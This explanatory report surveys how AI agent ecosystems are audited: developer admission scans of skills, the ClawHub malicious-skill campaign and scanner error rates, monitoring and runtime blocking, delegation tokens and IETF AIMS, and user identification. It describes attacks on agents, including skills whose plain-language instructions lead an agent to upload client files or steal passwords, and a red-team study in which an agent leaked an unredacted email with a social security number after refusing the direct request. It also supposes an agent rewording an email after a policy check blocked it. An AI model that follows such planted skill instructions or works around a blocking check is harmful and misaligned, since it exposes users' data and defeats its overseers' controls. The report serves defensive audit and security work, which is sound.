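# Auditing AI agent ecosystems: how developers and users are monitored, scored and sanctioned

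## The parties in an agent ecosystem and what an audit does

An AI agent is software that pursues a task by taking actions, such as calling tools, sending messages or making payments, with limited supervision. Most agents run on a large language model. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the tool calls and usually records the run. Developers distribute agents and their add-ons (skills) much as they distribute phone apps, and businesses connect them to mailboxes, customer records and payment accounts. The parties that build, distribute, run and use agents make up an agent ecosystem. In an audit, an auditor checks the conduct or system of one of these parties against stated criteria and reaches a finding based on the evidence.

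Suppose an accounting firm uses an agent for its correspondence. An employee tells the agent to send a client his tax file. The agent picks the wrong contact from the address book and emails the file to a stranger, who rings the firm the next day. At least six parties are connected to that email.

| Party | Role | What may have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Trains the language model and supplies it to others | The model confused two similar names |
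| Developer | Builds and publishes the agent, or a skill that it uses | The email skill never checks the recipient |
| Agent store | Distributes agents and skills | The store listed a skill that nobody had examined |
| Operator | Puts the agent into service and configures it (here, the firm) | The firm switched off the approval step |
| User | Gives the instruction (here, the employee) | The instruction was ambiguous |
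| Third parties | Have no part in running the agent | Nothing; the client bears the loss |

One company can fill several of these roles, and the names vary. Many authors call the operator a deployer, which is also the term used in the EU's AI Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes how the Act separates model providers, system providers and deployers, and adds that responsibility for reducing a risk rarely rests with one of them alone.

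The division of control is easy to see in products already on sale. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Nearly all of them depended on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so the company selling an agent often had not built its model. One case study is HubSpot's Breeze, which lets a business assemble its own agents by filling in prompt templates. HubSpot cannot foresee every use its customers will find for these agents, and the customers cannot inspect the model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) makes the more general point that no single actor in the supply chain has a complete picture of how the system works. It also notes that deployers, who adapt a model to the setting where harm occurs, are often smaller and less technically capable than the company that trained it.

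Published documents add little information. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of 30 agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. For 23 agents, they found no information on third-party testing. Companies may well test more than they disclose, but the researchers gave them four weeks to correct the entries and received substantive comments on only four agents.

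In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) begin with almost the same accident as the accounting firm's. An agent reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it, and the next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. They ask what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible.

Even establishing what happened can be difficult. The agent may have tried to send a different email, been stopped by a policy check, changed the wording and obtained a person's approval on the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the final message cannot tell whether the agent followed the rule from the start or found a way around it. The email broke a rule only if one was in force at the time and was definite enough to apply. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports that regulators want deployers to be responsible,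 while practitioners say that deployers struggle to oversee every agent and decision. In May 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and five partner agencies named "accountability gaps" among the risks of agentic AI.

A laboratory case shows that the question of who is to blame can remain open even when it is clear what an agent did. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave agents their own email accounts, file storage and chat channels, and let twenty researchers try to break them over two weeks. In one trial, they planted a social security number, bank details and medical details in the mailbox of an agent's owner. Someone with no authority over the agent asked for the social security number, and the agent refused. When asked for the whole email, however, the agent handed it over unredacted. This was a deliberate attack in an exploratory study, so it shows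 that such a leak can happen but not how often. The researchers had the full conversation and knew exactly what the agent had done, but they still left open whether the blame belongs to the person who asked or to whoever built the agent without adequate safeguards.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish between accountability, auditability and auditing, terms that people tend to use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, and a system reaches it when an auditor can establish whether the system followed the policy and, if not, who or what was responsible. Auditability is a property of a system that produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to establish this. Auditing is the work of reconstructing what the system did, checking it against the policy and assigning responsibility.

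Either auditing or auditability can exist without the other. The accounting firm could hire an auditor who finds that the agent kept no usable record, or the agent could keep excellent records that nobody ever reads. Nian and colleagues argue that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, which seems right, since a finding with no evidence behind it is a guess. But an auditable system is not necessarily accountable. Their definition of accountability also leaves out part of the ordinary meaning, which is that somebody has the power to make the responsible party answer. Whether that party is legally liable is a separate question.

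An audit also differs from several practices that companies already have and sometimes offer instead. One is evaluation before release, in which the developer or an outside tester tries the agent on prepared tasks. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that such tests do not account for changes made after release, when operators and users retrain the system, connect it to new tools or arrange the calls to the model differently. In the example, the developer may have tested the agent with the approval step on. Inspecting the operator's actual set-up would help, but *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) notes that a configuration can show only what an agent could do, so a run record is needed to establish what it did.

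Monitoring is continuous observation of an agent at work, and it doesn't necessarily leave a record for an auditor. Chan and colleagues compare it to a messaging app's filter that deletes harmful messages as soon as they appear, which is separate from keeping the chat history. Monitoring catches only what a person, or more likely a program, can recognise as wrong at the time. It suits clear rules, such as a spending cap or a list of forbidden tools. But a tax file going to a valid address in the firm's own address book would probably look like normal business. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) insists in its framework for agentic AI that humans remain accountable, but concedes that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale.

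Runtime blocking goes beyond monitoring by stopping an action before it takes effect. It can prevent harm that an audit would find too late, such as the loss of a client's file. Nian and colleagues accept that blocking matters a great deal, but argue that somebody still has to explain why the system blocked one action, what it did when it allowed another, and who overrode it. Blocking can also support an audit, since a program that intercepts each email to check it can write a signed record of the email, the check and the result. Nian and colleagues also argue that better-behaved models won't make audits unnecessary, because many failures come from changed tools, faulty skills or human approvals, and even a perfectly aligned model leaves no usable evidence if the system around it keeps none.

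An audit after the event depends on whatever evidence survives, and the auditor cannot recreate a log entry that nobody wrote. Nian and colleagues therefore want to scan before release for problems such as an email skill with no logging, intercept and record actions during the run, and reconstruct events afterwards. Their evidence comes from separate studies of each stage, all using tools they built themselves. They acknowledge that they have not yet carried out an audit from beginning to end on a single deployed system.

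### The visibility proposals of 2024

Much of this vocabulary comes from Chan and colleagues, who wrote when agents still sometimes failed at simple tasks. They were concerned that nobody outside the companies knew where, why, how and by whom agents were being used. They called this information "visibility" and examined three ways to get more of it.

An agent identifier is a mark on an agent's output indicating that an agent, or a particular agent, produced it. It could be a watermark on an image or a line in the header of a request to another computer system. The identifier could lead to an "agent card" listing the underlying system, its test results, the tools it can access and the people and companies behind it. Chan and colleagues give the example of a regulator who receives reports of an agent running financial scams. If the transactions carry an identifier, the regulator can find the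 matching card and ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down.

Their second measure was real-time monitoring, and their third was activity logs, which record an agent's inputs and outputs for use after an incident. Both the deployer and the provider of an outside tool could keep logs. In the accounting example, the company running the agent would keep one record and the mail service would keep another.

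Chan and colleagues did not call for these measures to be introduced immediately, and their reasons still hold. If agents do much of what people now do, a record of an agent's activity is nearly a record of its user's, and a government or company could abuse it. Some cloud providers were already promising business customers that they would not log their use of a model. Google's version of the promise kept logs for 72 hours, which would help someone who called the next day but not the next week. The measures would also miss anyone who downloads a model and runs an agent on their own hardware, because this bypasses the deployer. Chan and colleagues looked to the companies that rent out computing power to cover the largest of these cases.

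Identifiers were not yet widespread by the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues found that 7 of the 30 agents they studied published stable identifying details that a website could check, while 6 presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically, so the receiving site could verify where they came from.

### The ColorEcosystem blueprint

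Chan and colleagues set out measures for deployers, tool providers and regulators to consider. *ColorEcosystem* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, October 2025), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the phone maker OPPO, sketches a far more centralised market. Developers would publish agents to a single kind of store, and each user would have an "agent carrier", a personal assistant that holds the data the user has agreed to share. An "agent audit", run by "authoritative third-party institutions with notarization power", would oversee both.

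Developers face two audits before the store will list their agent. The security audit looks for vulnerabilities the developer left in by mistake and trojans, viruses or backdoors the developer put in on purpose. The agent must pass this audit in full under "zero-trust" conditions, meaning that the auditor trusts nothing about it without checking. The information audit checks that the agent comes with complete instructions and the developer's details, so that users know whom to contact.

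Users face two more audits. The behaviour audit checks whether someone is using a harmless agent for malicious purposes, such as spam or phishing. The content audit checks whether what users generate with the agent is defamatory, discriminatory, violent, pornographic or otherwise offensive. Wu and colleagues require users to pass both audits before invoking an agent from the store. If an action fails any of the four audits, the system rejects it.

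Wu and colleagues present a blueprint and report no tests of its four audits. They have published code for part of the design without saying which part. They give no rule for scoring developers or users and no graded sanctions, so a missing instruction manual and a hidden trojan lead to the same refusal. The placement of the user audits is also hard to follow, because there is no generated content to examine before the agent runs. The auditor would have to judge the request or the user's past record, and the proposal does not specify which. By the definitions above, the behaviour audit looks more like monitoring combined with blocking than an audit.

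Of these audits, only the security audit might have helped with the misdirected tax file, and only if the fault lay in the published skill. The employee had no bad intent and would have passed the behaviour audit. The file is not offensive, so it would have passed the content audit, and the information audit would at most have supplied the developer's telephone number. If the firm had switched off the approval step, nothing in the blueprint would clearly apply, because Wu and colleagues divide people into developers and users, with no separate category for operators. Their audits mainly target malice and defective products, and largely leave out ordinary mistakes in configuration or use.

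Wu and colleagues recognise that the central auditor will be hard to create. They say authoritative bodies or manufacturers would have to take the lead, and they do not expect this to happen quickly. An auditor led by manufacturers would also be less of a third party than the design calls for. In the meantime, they suggest relying on manufacturers' existing supervision, which responds to bad behaviour after it appears. They acknowledge that this lags behind the harm but value its low cost. They also suggest that a few manufacturers form a decentralised "alliance chain" and audit agents jointly until a central body can take over. The phrase is probably a translation of the Chinese term for a consortium blockchain, a ledger that a fixed group of firms maintains together. The proposal leaves open how those firms would settle a disagreement over a finding, or treat an agent made by one of them.

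Chan and colleagues describe in some detail which records to keep and who could keep them, but leave it to deployers and regulators to act on the results. Wu and colleagues give their auditor the power to stop any agent or user, but hardly discuss what records it would examine first. An audit of the accounting firm's email needs evidence that neither the firm, the developer nor the model provider could have slanted in its own favor, and it needs someone who can act on the finding against whichever of them was at fault.

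## How developers are checked before and after release

If a fault in the email skill caused the accounting firm's misdirected email, the store could first have caught it when the developer submitted the skill. An admission audit decides whether a store will list an agent or a skill. The security and information audits that Wu and colleagues propose would be admission audits, but they exist only as a design. Several stores already run narrower, automated checks, and in 2026 researchers began to measure how well these work.

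### What an admission audit examines

A skill is usually a folder with a text file of instructions and sometimes scripts or reference documents. The agent reads the instructions and follows them using whatever access it already has. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* that an attacker can hide harmful behaviour in either the scripts or the plain-language instructions. For example, the instructions could tell the agent to upload a client's spreadsheet to an outside address for checking, which requires no code.

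An auditor can start with the code. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes an open-source scanner of the same name that traces data from where it enters a program, such as a user's message or the model's output, to operations that can do damage, such as running a command or querying a database. If the data reaches such an operation unchecked, the scanner reports a flaw. Each finding has a confidence score, which starts at 0.90 in functions that the model can call as tools and at 0.55 in ordinary code. A check on the data cuts the score to a fifth of its value. The scanner recommends immediate action at 0.92 or above and suppresses anything below 0.30.

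The auditor then compares the skill's declared permissions with its purpose. An email skill needs the address book and the outbox but has little reason to read saved browser passwords. Developers often declare no permissions, and Yang and colleagues found scanners that treated this omission as a sign of malice, though it isn't one.

The tool configuration determines which outside services the agent can reach and with what rights. Of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index, 20 support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. Agent Audit checks nine formats of MCP configuration file for problems such as overly broad file access, servers from unverified sources and missing authentication. General-purpose code scanners mostly don't check these files.

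In the supply chain check, the auditor examines any other packages the skill installs and any tools it calls that are run by unknown third parties. The auditor checks whether the developer has fixed the versions of these components and whether any has a known flaw or imitates the name of a trusted tool. The documentation check then compares what the skill is supposed to do with what its files do. SkillSpector, a scanner from the chipmaker Nvidia, uses a language model to make this comparison.

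Audits have been weakest at verifying developers' identities. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that no marketplace linked a publication to a verified identity. At the start of 2026, anyone with an account more than a week old could publish on ClawHub, the store for the open-source agent OpenClaw.

### What a scan sees and what only a run reveals

Zhang and colleagues tested their scanner, Agent Audit, on 22 samples containing 42 known flaws. It found 40 and raised six false alarms, while the general-purpose scanners Semgrep and Bandit found 10 and 11. The same team built the scanner and the benchmark, so Agent Audit would probably do worse on unfamiliar code. It follows data only within a single function, checks other languages much less thoroughly than Python, and never runs the agent.

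Nian and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the Agent Audit paper, report using Agent Audit to scan six well-known open-source agent projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. The scan produced 617 security findings, 269 of them rated critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool function accepted input from the model without validating it, so a manipulated model could pass a harmful command to the tool. They also report scanning 18,899 community-written skills from ClawHub.

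These figures measure security gaps, not auditability, as Nian and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that the two are closely linked, because a system with unvalidated tool inputs cannot produce trustworthy records. This is plausible where an attacker who takes over the agent can also rewrite its log. But a project with an injection flaw might still keep a complete log on another machine, and secure code doesn't guarantee that a project logs anything. So the scan doesn't show how many of the six projects could support an audit. It also doesn't show how many of the 617 findings an attacker could exploit. Only 134 were in the highest confidence tier, and several of the projects are research code that few businesses would deploy.

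Someone has to run the agent to find out whether a suspected flaw is real, because the model may never call the vulnerable tool, or a built-in safeguard may stop it. *AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates this test. It maps the agent's components and how data passes between them, marking the suspected weaknesses and existing safeguards. It then looks for routes from something an outsider can influence to a dangerous operation. For each route, it writes a test input, places it in a realistic conversation of several turns, and checks whether a security violation occurs.

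On five popular coding agents, this procedure triggered 44 flaws, 12 of which now have entries in the public register of software vulnerabilities. It tried an average of 14 suspected routes per agent, and 8.8 of them worked. On Langflow, a program for building agents, Lv and colleagues confirmed 11 flaws with their system and none with Agent Audit. The comparison favours tools that run the agent because it counts only flaws confirmed in a run, but those are also the flaws a developer most needs to fix. The procedure takes about 40 minutes per agent and requires the source code, the prompts and a safe copy of the working environment. Lv and colleagues assume that the auditor is a trusted insider, such as the agent's maintainer, and a store would rarely have the same access.

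AgentLens looks for mistakes in how an agent is built. Deliberate malice can be harder to recognise, even when the agent is observed running. *MalSkillBench* (2026) points out that ordinary malicious software usually acts when somebody installs it, whereas a malicious skill acts while the agent is working for the user. Reading a password can then look like part of logging in, and collecting files can look like preparation for the task.

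### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Koi Security began auditing ClawHub in late January 2026. It found that 341 of 2,857 skills (about 12%) were malicious, and disclosed the campaign, which it named ClawHavoc, on 1 February. The malicious skills were presented as useful tools but stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency. Some had names similar to those of popular skills, and the attackers inflated their download counts and ratings. By 5 February, another security group had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*. The malware-scanning service VirusTotal (2026) had by then analysed 314 malicious skills from a single publisher.

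Later counts vary widely. *ASTELD* (2026) credits the security company Bitdefender with finding more than 824 malicious skills among over 10,700, while *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) gives 824 as an update of Koi's figure. A survey summarised in *SKILLLITE* (2026) covered 98,380 skills from public registries and confirmed only 157 (0.16%) as malicious from their behaviour.

The counts differ partly because the studies used different standards of proof and partly because some counted copies. *Technical Report* (2026), which confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand, counts each copy separately when attackers republish a skill under new names and authors. After removing duplicates from a collection of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, Yang and colleagues had 193 left and could confirm only 148 of those as malicious. They also rechecked the 157 from the large survey and confirmed 95. A user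 browsing the store is exposed to every copy, so the larger counts better reflect the danger in early February, while the smaller ones better reflect how many different attacks a scanner has to recognise.

The store changed its procedure within days. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reported in February that ClawHub now sent every published skill to VirusTotal. According to OpenClaw, the store computes a digital fingerprint of the skill's files and looks it up in VirusTotal's database. If it finds no existing analysis, a language model examines the whole package. ClawHub approves skills with a benign verdict, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It repeats the scan daily. OpenClaw conceded that scanning was "not a silver bullet", because a harmful instruction in ordinary language matches no virus signature.

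Between February and May, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked despite its scans. After Unit 42 reported the skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the publishers' accounts. In June, the store added SkillSpector and a "Skill Card" for each skill, stating what it does, who published it and where it came from. Mitchell (2026), in *OpenClaw adds NVIDIA SkillSpector to ClawHub checks*, reports that ClawHub verifies the cards rather than simply accepting the publisher's description. Knowing which account published a skill is not enough to identify the person or company that can be held accountable for it.

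The best evidence on whether such scanners work comes from Yang and colleagues, who published a test of six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills in November 2026. Most of the scanners use a language model, and the results depend heavily on which model they use. The table shows one setting for each of five scanners and the cost of scanning one skill.

| Scanner and model in the test | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills blocked | Cost per skill | Used by |
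|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rule-based engine | 92.6% | 0% | No model fees | ClawHub |
| SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 | 5.8% | 22.2% | $0.16 | ClawHub, SkillMD |
| AI-Infra-Guard with GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 8.5% | $0.55 | ClawHub |
| skill-scanner with Qwen3.6 | 4.9% | 17.8% | $0.0004 | SkillMD |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 7.0% | 6.3% | $0.001 | No store |

ClawHub's own engine caught only 66 of the 886 malicious skills, although the store also uses other checks. The most accurate scanner overall was skill-vetter, which no store in the study had adopted.

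Scanners also flag harmless skills, and because malicious skills are rare, these false alarms can far outnumber the real catches. Suppose a store holds 98,380 skills, of which 157 are malicious, as in the large survey. At the error rates in the table, skill-vetter would catch about 146 of the malicious skills and block about 6,200 harmless ones, or some 42 false alarms for each real catch. The true ratio could be lower, since Yang and colleagues' harmless samples include some that other researchers had mistaken for malicious. Warnings are even more common on ClawHub itself, where SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of the roughly 85,000 skills for which Yang and colleagues collected reports. Users who see that warning so often will soon learn to ignore it.

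Many of these errors come from judging an action without its context. One scanner blocked a phone-calling skill because it sent its access key to the phone service, which had issued the key for that purpose. In 324 of its 412 misses across the three models, AI-Infra-Guard made the opposite error, identifying the suspicious behaviour and then dismissing it at the review stage. Yang and colleagues improved skill-vetter in eight of nine test settings just by rewriting its instructions.

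### What developers disclose

Store scanners examine files that anyone can download, but most of the best-known agents are closed products. Staufer and colleagues found that 23 of the 30 agents in their index were fully closed. To learn how closed agents were tested, outsiders depend on what the developers publish.

The researchers found no published results from internal safety testing for 25 of the 30 agents, and nothing public on third-party testing for 23. They could document outside tests for only three agents, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. Four agents had their own system card, a formal report on the safety of the whole agent and not only its underlying model. Nine had published scores on capability tests.

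Business products tend to offer a different kind of assurance, which is compliance with general standards such as the security certifications SOC 2 and ISO 27001. Only five of the 30 agents had no documented compliance with any such standard. These certifications cover how a company manages its systems and data, and give little evidence about whether an agent will make mistakes such as emailing the wrong client. HubSpot's Breeze had also undergone a penetration test, in which hired testers try to break in, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results, so a business choosing an agent can learn little more than that the test took place.

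### Agents that change after approval

An admission audit applies only to the version the auditor examined. The accounting firm's email skill could pass in March and leak files in April because the developer published an update. Updates are the easiest change to deal with, since new files produce a new fingerprint. The store can scan the new files, and the old approval should not carry over.

A tool that depends on a remote server is harder to audit. One skill that Unit 42 found gave financial advice from a product list on its publisher's server. The publisher could change the recommendations in every installed copy at any time without changing the skill's files, so a daily scan of those files would miss the change. An auditor would have to monitor what the skill fetches, or the store would have to refuse skills that take instructions from servers it cannot check.

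The model can change too. Nine of the 30 agents in the index let customers choose among models from different providers, and approval of an agent running one model is weak evidence of how it will behave with another. Yang and colleagues found that skill-vetter blocked 6.3% of a set of harmless skills when it used Qwen3.6 and 30.8% of the same set when it used GPT-5.4. An agent that handles email could change its behaviour just as much when its provider replaces the model, even if neither the developer nor the store has changed any code.

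The usual answer is continuous auditing, which repeats the checks on a schedule and after every change. Scanning is cheap enough for this. At the prices in the table, one pass over ClawHub's roughly 85,000 skills would cost about $34 with skill-scanner and about $47,000 with AI-Infra-Guard. Running AI-Infra-Guard daily would cost about $17 million a year, but Yang and colleagues found that scanners that used more computation were not more accurate. False alarms are a bigger burden than the price of scanning. At skill-vetter's error rate, a first pass would flag over 5,000 harmless skills, and someone would have to review them to avoid blocking honest developers. Later passes would need less review because the store could keep its earlier decisions on unchanged files.

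Running 85,000 tests of agents in operation, at AgentLens's 40 minutes each, would take about six and a half years of machine time. This is only a rough indication of scale, because skills are smaller than whole agents and many machines can work in parallel. Demand for testing would also come in bursts. Nearly all the agents in the index rely on three families of models, so one new model release could make thousands of approvals out of date on the same day.

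Auditors may be able to avoid some of this work. USC's *The Auditable AI Ecosystem*, a catalogue of research tools, describes a method for use before a planned change. It sorts an agent's recorded runs into those that would go as before, those that would stop, and those that need new tests. The method assumes that the unchanged parts behave as they did and that the agent doesn't anticipate the change. It also needs good records of earlier runs, which many agents don't keep.

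A sensible policy would scan every new version, rerun the agent when its model or tools change, and save the most thorough tests for agents that can move money or send private data. Even continuous re-auditing would leave a gap between a change and the next check. ClawHub, for example, scans a skill after it is published, and a malicious skill can copy a password in a single run.

### Agents outside the stores

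These checks don't apply to an agent that never goes through a store that runs them. A developer can share a skill as a link or a file, and a company can build an agent for its own staff. Some catalogues don't check skills either. Yang and colleagues found no scanner at SkillsMP, which indexes over four million skill files. *SKILLLITE* reports that in June 2026 CERT-EU, the EU's cybersecurity service, described a fake DeepSeek skill for OpenClaw that had tricked developers and agents into carrying out harmful installation steps.

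The operator can do some of the checking itself. Agent Audit is free and scans 22,000 lines of code in under a second, so a firm with a programmer could run it on any code it downloads. The accounting firm probably has no programmer, and even a programmer couldn't scan a closed product, because its code isn't available.

Any agent, wherever it came from, needs services such as mail providers, banks and online shops to do anything of consequence, and these services could refuse agents that no auditor has certified. Some platforms already object to agents they cannot identify. Staufer and colleagues report that Amazon threatened legal action because Comet, a browser agent from Perplexity, did not identify itself as an agent when it visited the site.

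### Certification as market power

A platform that can turn away uncertified agents can protect its customers and also keep out competitors. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, analyse this as a question of bargaining power. They ask who should decide whether an agent may shop or book through a user's account when the user already has permission to do so by hand.

If the platform decides whether an agent gets access, it can wait until users and developers have spent money adapting the agent to its site, then threaten to block it unless they give up a larger share of the gains. Economists call this hold-up, and developers who expect it invest less.

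Zhang and Xu divide the gains by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds when the parties join the deal in every possible order. In an invented example, the user, developer and platform gain 90 together and nothing if any one of them refuses, so each receives 30. Suppose the user then gets a protected right to employ the agent, which lets the user and developer secure 60 without the platform. The platform now adds 30 if it joins last and nothing otherwise. It joins last in a third of the possible orders, so its share falls to 10, and the user and developer receive 40 each. The right of access shifts 20 from the platform to the other two without changing how safe the agent is.

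If users have an unconditional right to use agents on platforms, developers will spend too little on safety, because they bear only part of the harm when a careless agent overloads a site or exposes other people's data. As a compromise, Zhang and Xu propose "certified delegation". An agent gets protected access if it meets verifiable requirements, including the user's explicit and revocable permission, auditability and limits on data collection. The platform may not refuse such an agent merely for being automated, but it can refuse one that doesn't meet the requirements.

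This is a good argument for certification despite its effect on bargaining power, because without a certificate the platform can refuse everyone. However, the argument is based on a model. Losses fall under certified delegation in the simulations, but Zhang and Xu present these as illustrations, not estimates of any real dispute. They also find that no arrangement is best everywhere, and that platform control does better where the main danger is to privacy or to people outside the transaction.

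If the platform both writes the certification standard and judges compliance, it regains its veto. An independent certifier would remove that conflict of interest but could still make errors. In Yang and colleagues' test, the settings that caught most malicious skills also blocked between 6% and 50% of harmless ones. A small developer might lose access to a whole market because of one such error, so developers would need a quick appeal to someone other than the body that made the decision. When ClawHub introduced its scans in February, a developer who disputed a flag could email OpenClaw, which would review the case itself.

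## How users are identified and monitored

An agent whose developer passes every check can still do harm because of the person using it. To hold that person responsible, an auditor has to connect the agent's action to them. The accounting firm can do this fairly easily because it knows its employees. Providers of public services such as Claude or ChatGPT know many of their users only by their accounts, which people who want to stay hidden can open with disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards.

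### Accounts and the people behind them

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) shows that an account doesn't always identify the person using it. Anthropic accuses several Chinese AI companies of "illicit distillation", or secretly collecting a rival model's answers in bulk to train their own models. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, and it says these companies generally gained access through proxy services, which open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards. The table shows four of these distillation campaigns.

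| Company accused | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges with Claude | Period of the exchanges (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Over 23 million | May to July |
| Zhipu | 273 | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

These are one company's accusations against its competitors, and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) notes that Beijing has rejected similar claims by US intelligence. But even if Anthropic has named the wrong companies, a few organisations were hiding behind thousands of accounts. Anthropic also found the opposite, a single account that a reseller was using to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers.

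One way to identify users is to ask for proof of identity, which Anthropic does selectively. When its systems detect signs of abuse, such as resale or use from an unsupported country, they can require the user to verify their identity, and Anthropic bans accounts that fail. Most people therefore don't have to provide an identity document, but the check comes only after suspicious activity. The person who passes the check also may not be the one giving the agent its instructions.

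### Agent identifiers and authenticated delegation

The agent identifiers that Chan and colleagues proposed can show a website which agent sent a request, but not necessarily who asked the agent to act or whether that person was entitled to do so.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, set out a way to supply this information. Under authenticated delegation, a service can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person permitted the action. The design uses three tokens, which are small, digitally signed records:

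- The user's ID token identifies the person. Many websites already use such tokens when people sign in through an account they hold elsewhere.
- The agent ID token identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limits.
- The delegation token, which the user signs, contains the permission, its limits and its expiry date. It also contains digital fingerprints of the other two tokens, so nobody can transfer the permission to another agent or user without invalidating the signature.

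Information about an agent's limits can matter as much as its name. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's ordinary password. The portal treats it as a doctor and opens the whole record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can read only text, so it makes a diagnosis without the video and adds a routine caveat that nobody notices. With information about this limit, the portal could have flagged the video for a person to review.

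Defining the permission is harder than signing it, because people naturally describe tasks ("draft the financial report"), while computers reliably enforce limits on resources, such as a folder or a database. South and colleagues recommend basing permissions on resources. The user describes the limits in ordinary language, a language model translates them into formal rules, and the user checks the rules before they take effect. Even if the agent is tricked, it cannot open a folder that the rules exclude. However, South and colleagues leave testing the translation's accuracy to future work, and a user who couldn't have written the rules may not spot a mistake in them.

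### One grant from issue to use

The most developed version of this idea is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) describe how to combine existing standards into an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). They work at companies including Amazon's cloud division, OpenAI and Okta. An IETF working group adopted the draft, which has continued under the name AIMS since September 2026. Zhao points out that it is still a work in progress and creates no legal duty.

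AIMS relies mainly on OAuth, the standard that already lets a calendar app read someone's airline bookings without learning their airline password. A permission issued this way is called a grant. At the accounting firm, one would work as follows:

1. The firm's identity system gives the agent a unique identifier and a short-lived credential to prove that the identifier is its own. The language model must not have access to the credential, because an attacker could trick the model into revealing it.
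2. The employee tells the agent to send the tax file. The agent works out that it needs permission to send mail and directs her to the authorization server, the program that issues grants.
3. The employee signs in to the server and approves the request. The server sends the agent a code.
4. The agent proves its own identity to the server and exchanges the code for an access token. The token contains the agent's identifier, the employee's identifier, the service it is meant for and the actions it allows.
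5. The agent presents the token to the mail service. The service checks the signature, or asks the server whether the token is valid, and decides whether to send the email.
6. The firm's systems log the agent, the employee, the service, the requested action and the decision, along with the time and a reference number. They also record any risk assessment that affected the decision and any later withdrawal of the permission.

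The agent never sees the employee's password. If the server withdraws the grant, it can alert every service subscribed to such notices, and those services must stop accepting the token.

AIMS also doesn't treat a click on "approve" in the agent's own chat window as authorization until the server has tied it to a grant. Zhao shows how an audit of a sent email can depend on whether the server had done this.

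AIMS alone would probably not have stopped the misdirected tax file. A grant to send mail also covers mail to strangers, and Zhao notes that the minimum log fields omit the recipient. The firm would need a stricter policy of its own, like the one in an example Zhao made up for teaching, where each grant must name the recipient and contain a fingerprint of the attachment. An auditor could then compare the approval with what the mail gateway delivered, and the employee would have seen the stranger's name before approving.

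South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people who receive too many requests for permission grant them without reading. A grant is therefore good evidence that someone signed in as an employee approved a particular action, but poor evidence that the employee understood it.

Delegation becomes harder to follow when an agent passes part of its task to another agent. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had a method for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes credentials that prevent a sub-agent from gaining more permissions than the agent that called it. It also describes a system in which an agent shared by several users keeps its access as long as one independent authorization remains valid. This protects the other users when one withdraws a grant, but the withdrawal may not stop the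 agent.

Most tools are still far from this standard. IAMDevBox's *IETF AIMS* repeats a count of more than 5,200 open-source MCP servers, of which 8.5% used OAuth and 53% relied on static API keys. An API key is a long-lived password for software. Anyone who has the key can use it, so a request log shows which key was used but not who used it. Kasselman and colleagues advise against such keys for agents.

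### What behaviour and content audits look for

A grant records that a user allowed an action, but that user may be authorising fraud. Wu and colleagues propose behaviour and content audits to catch such misuse. Model providers already check both, mostly through automated monitoring followed by human investigation of selected cases.

Content checks work best against known material. Anthropic compares uploaded images with fingerprints of known child sexual abuse material, a method called hash matching. It also uses a classifier, a program trained to recognise a category of content, to find images that nobody has catalogued. Anthropic (2026) said in July that it had sent 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for such material between January and June. Hash matching accounted for 12,614 of them, and the classifier accounted for 2,018 that hash matching alone would have missed. These checks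 apply to what users upload, unlike Wu and colleagues' content audit, which covers what users generate.

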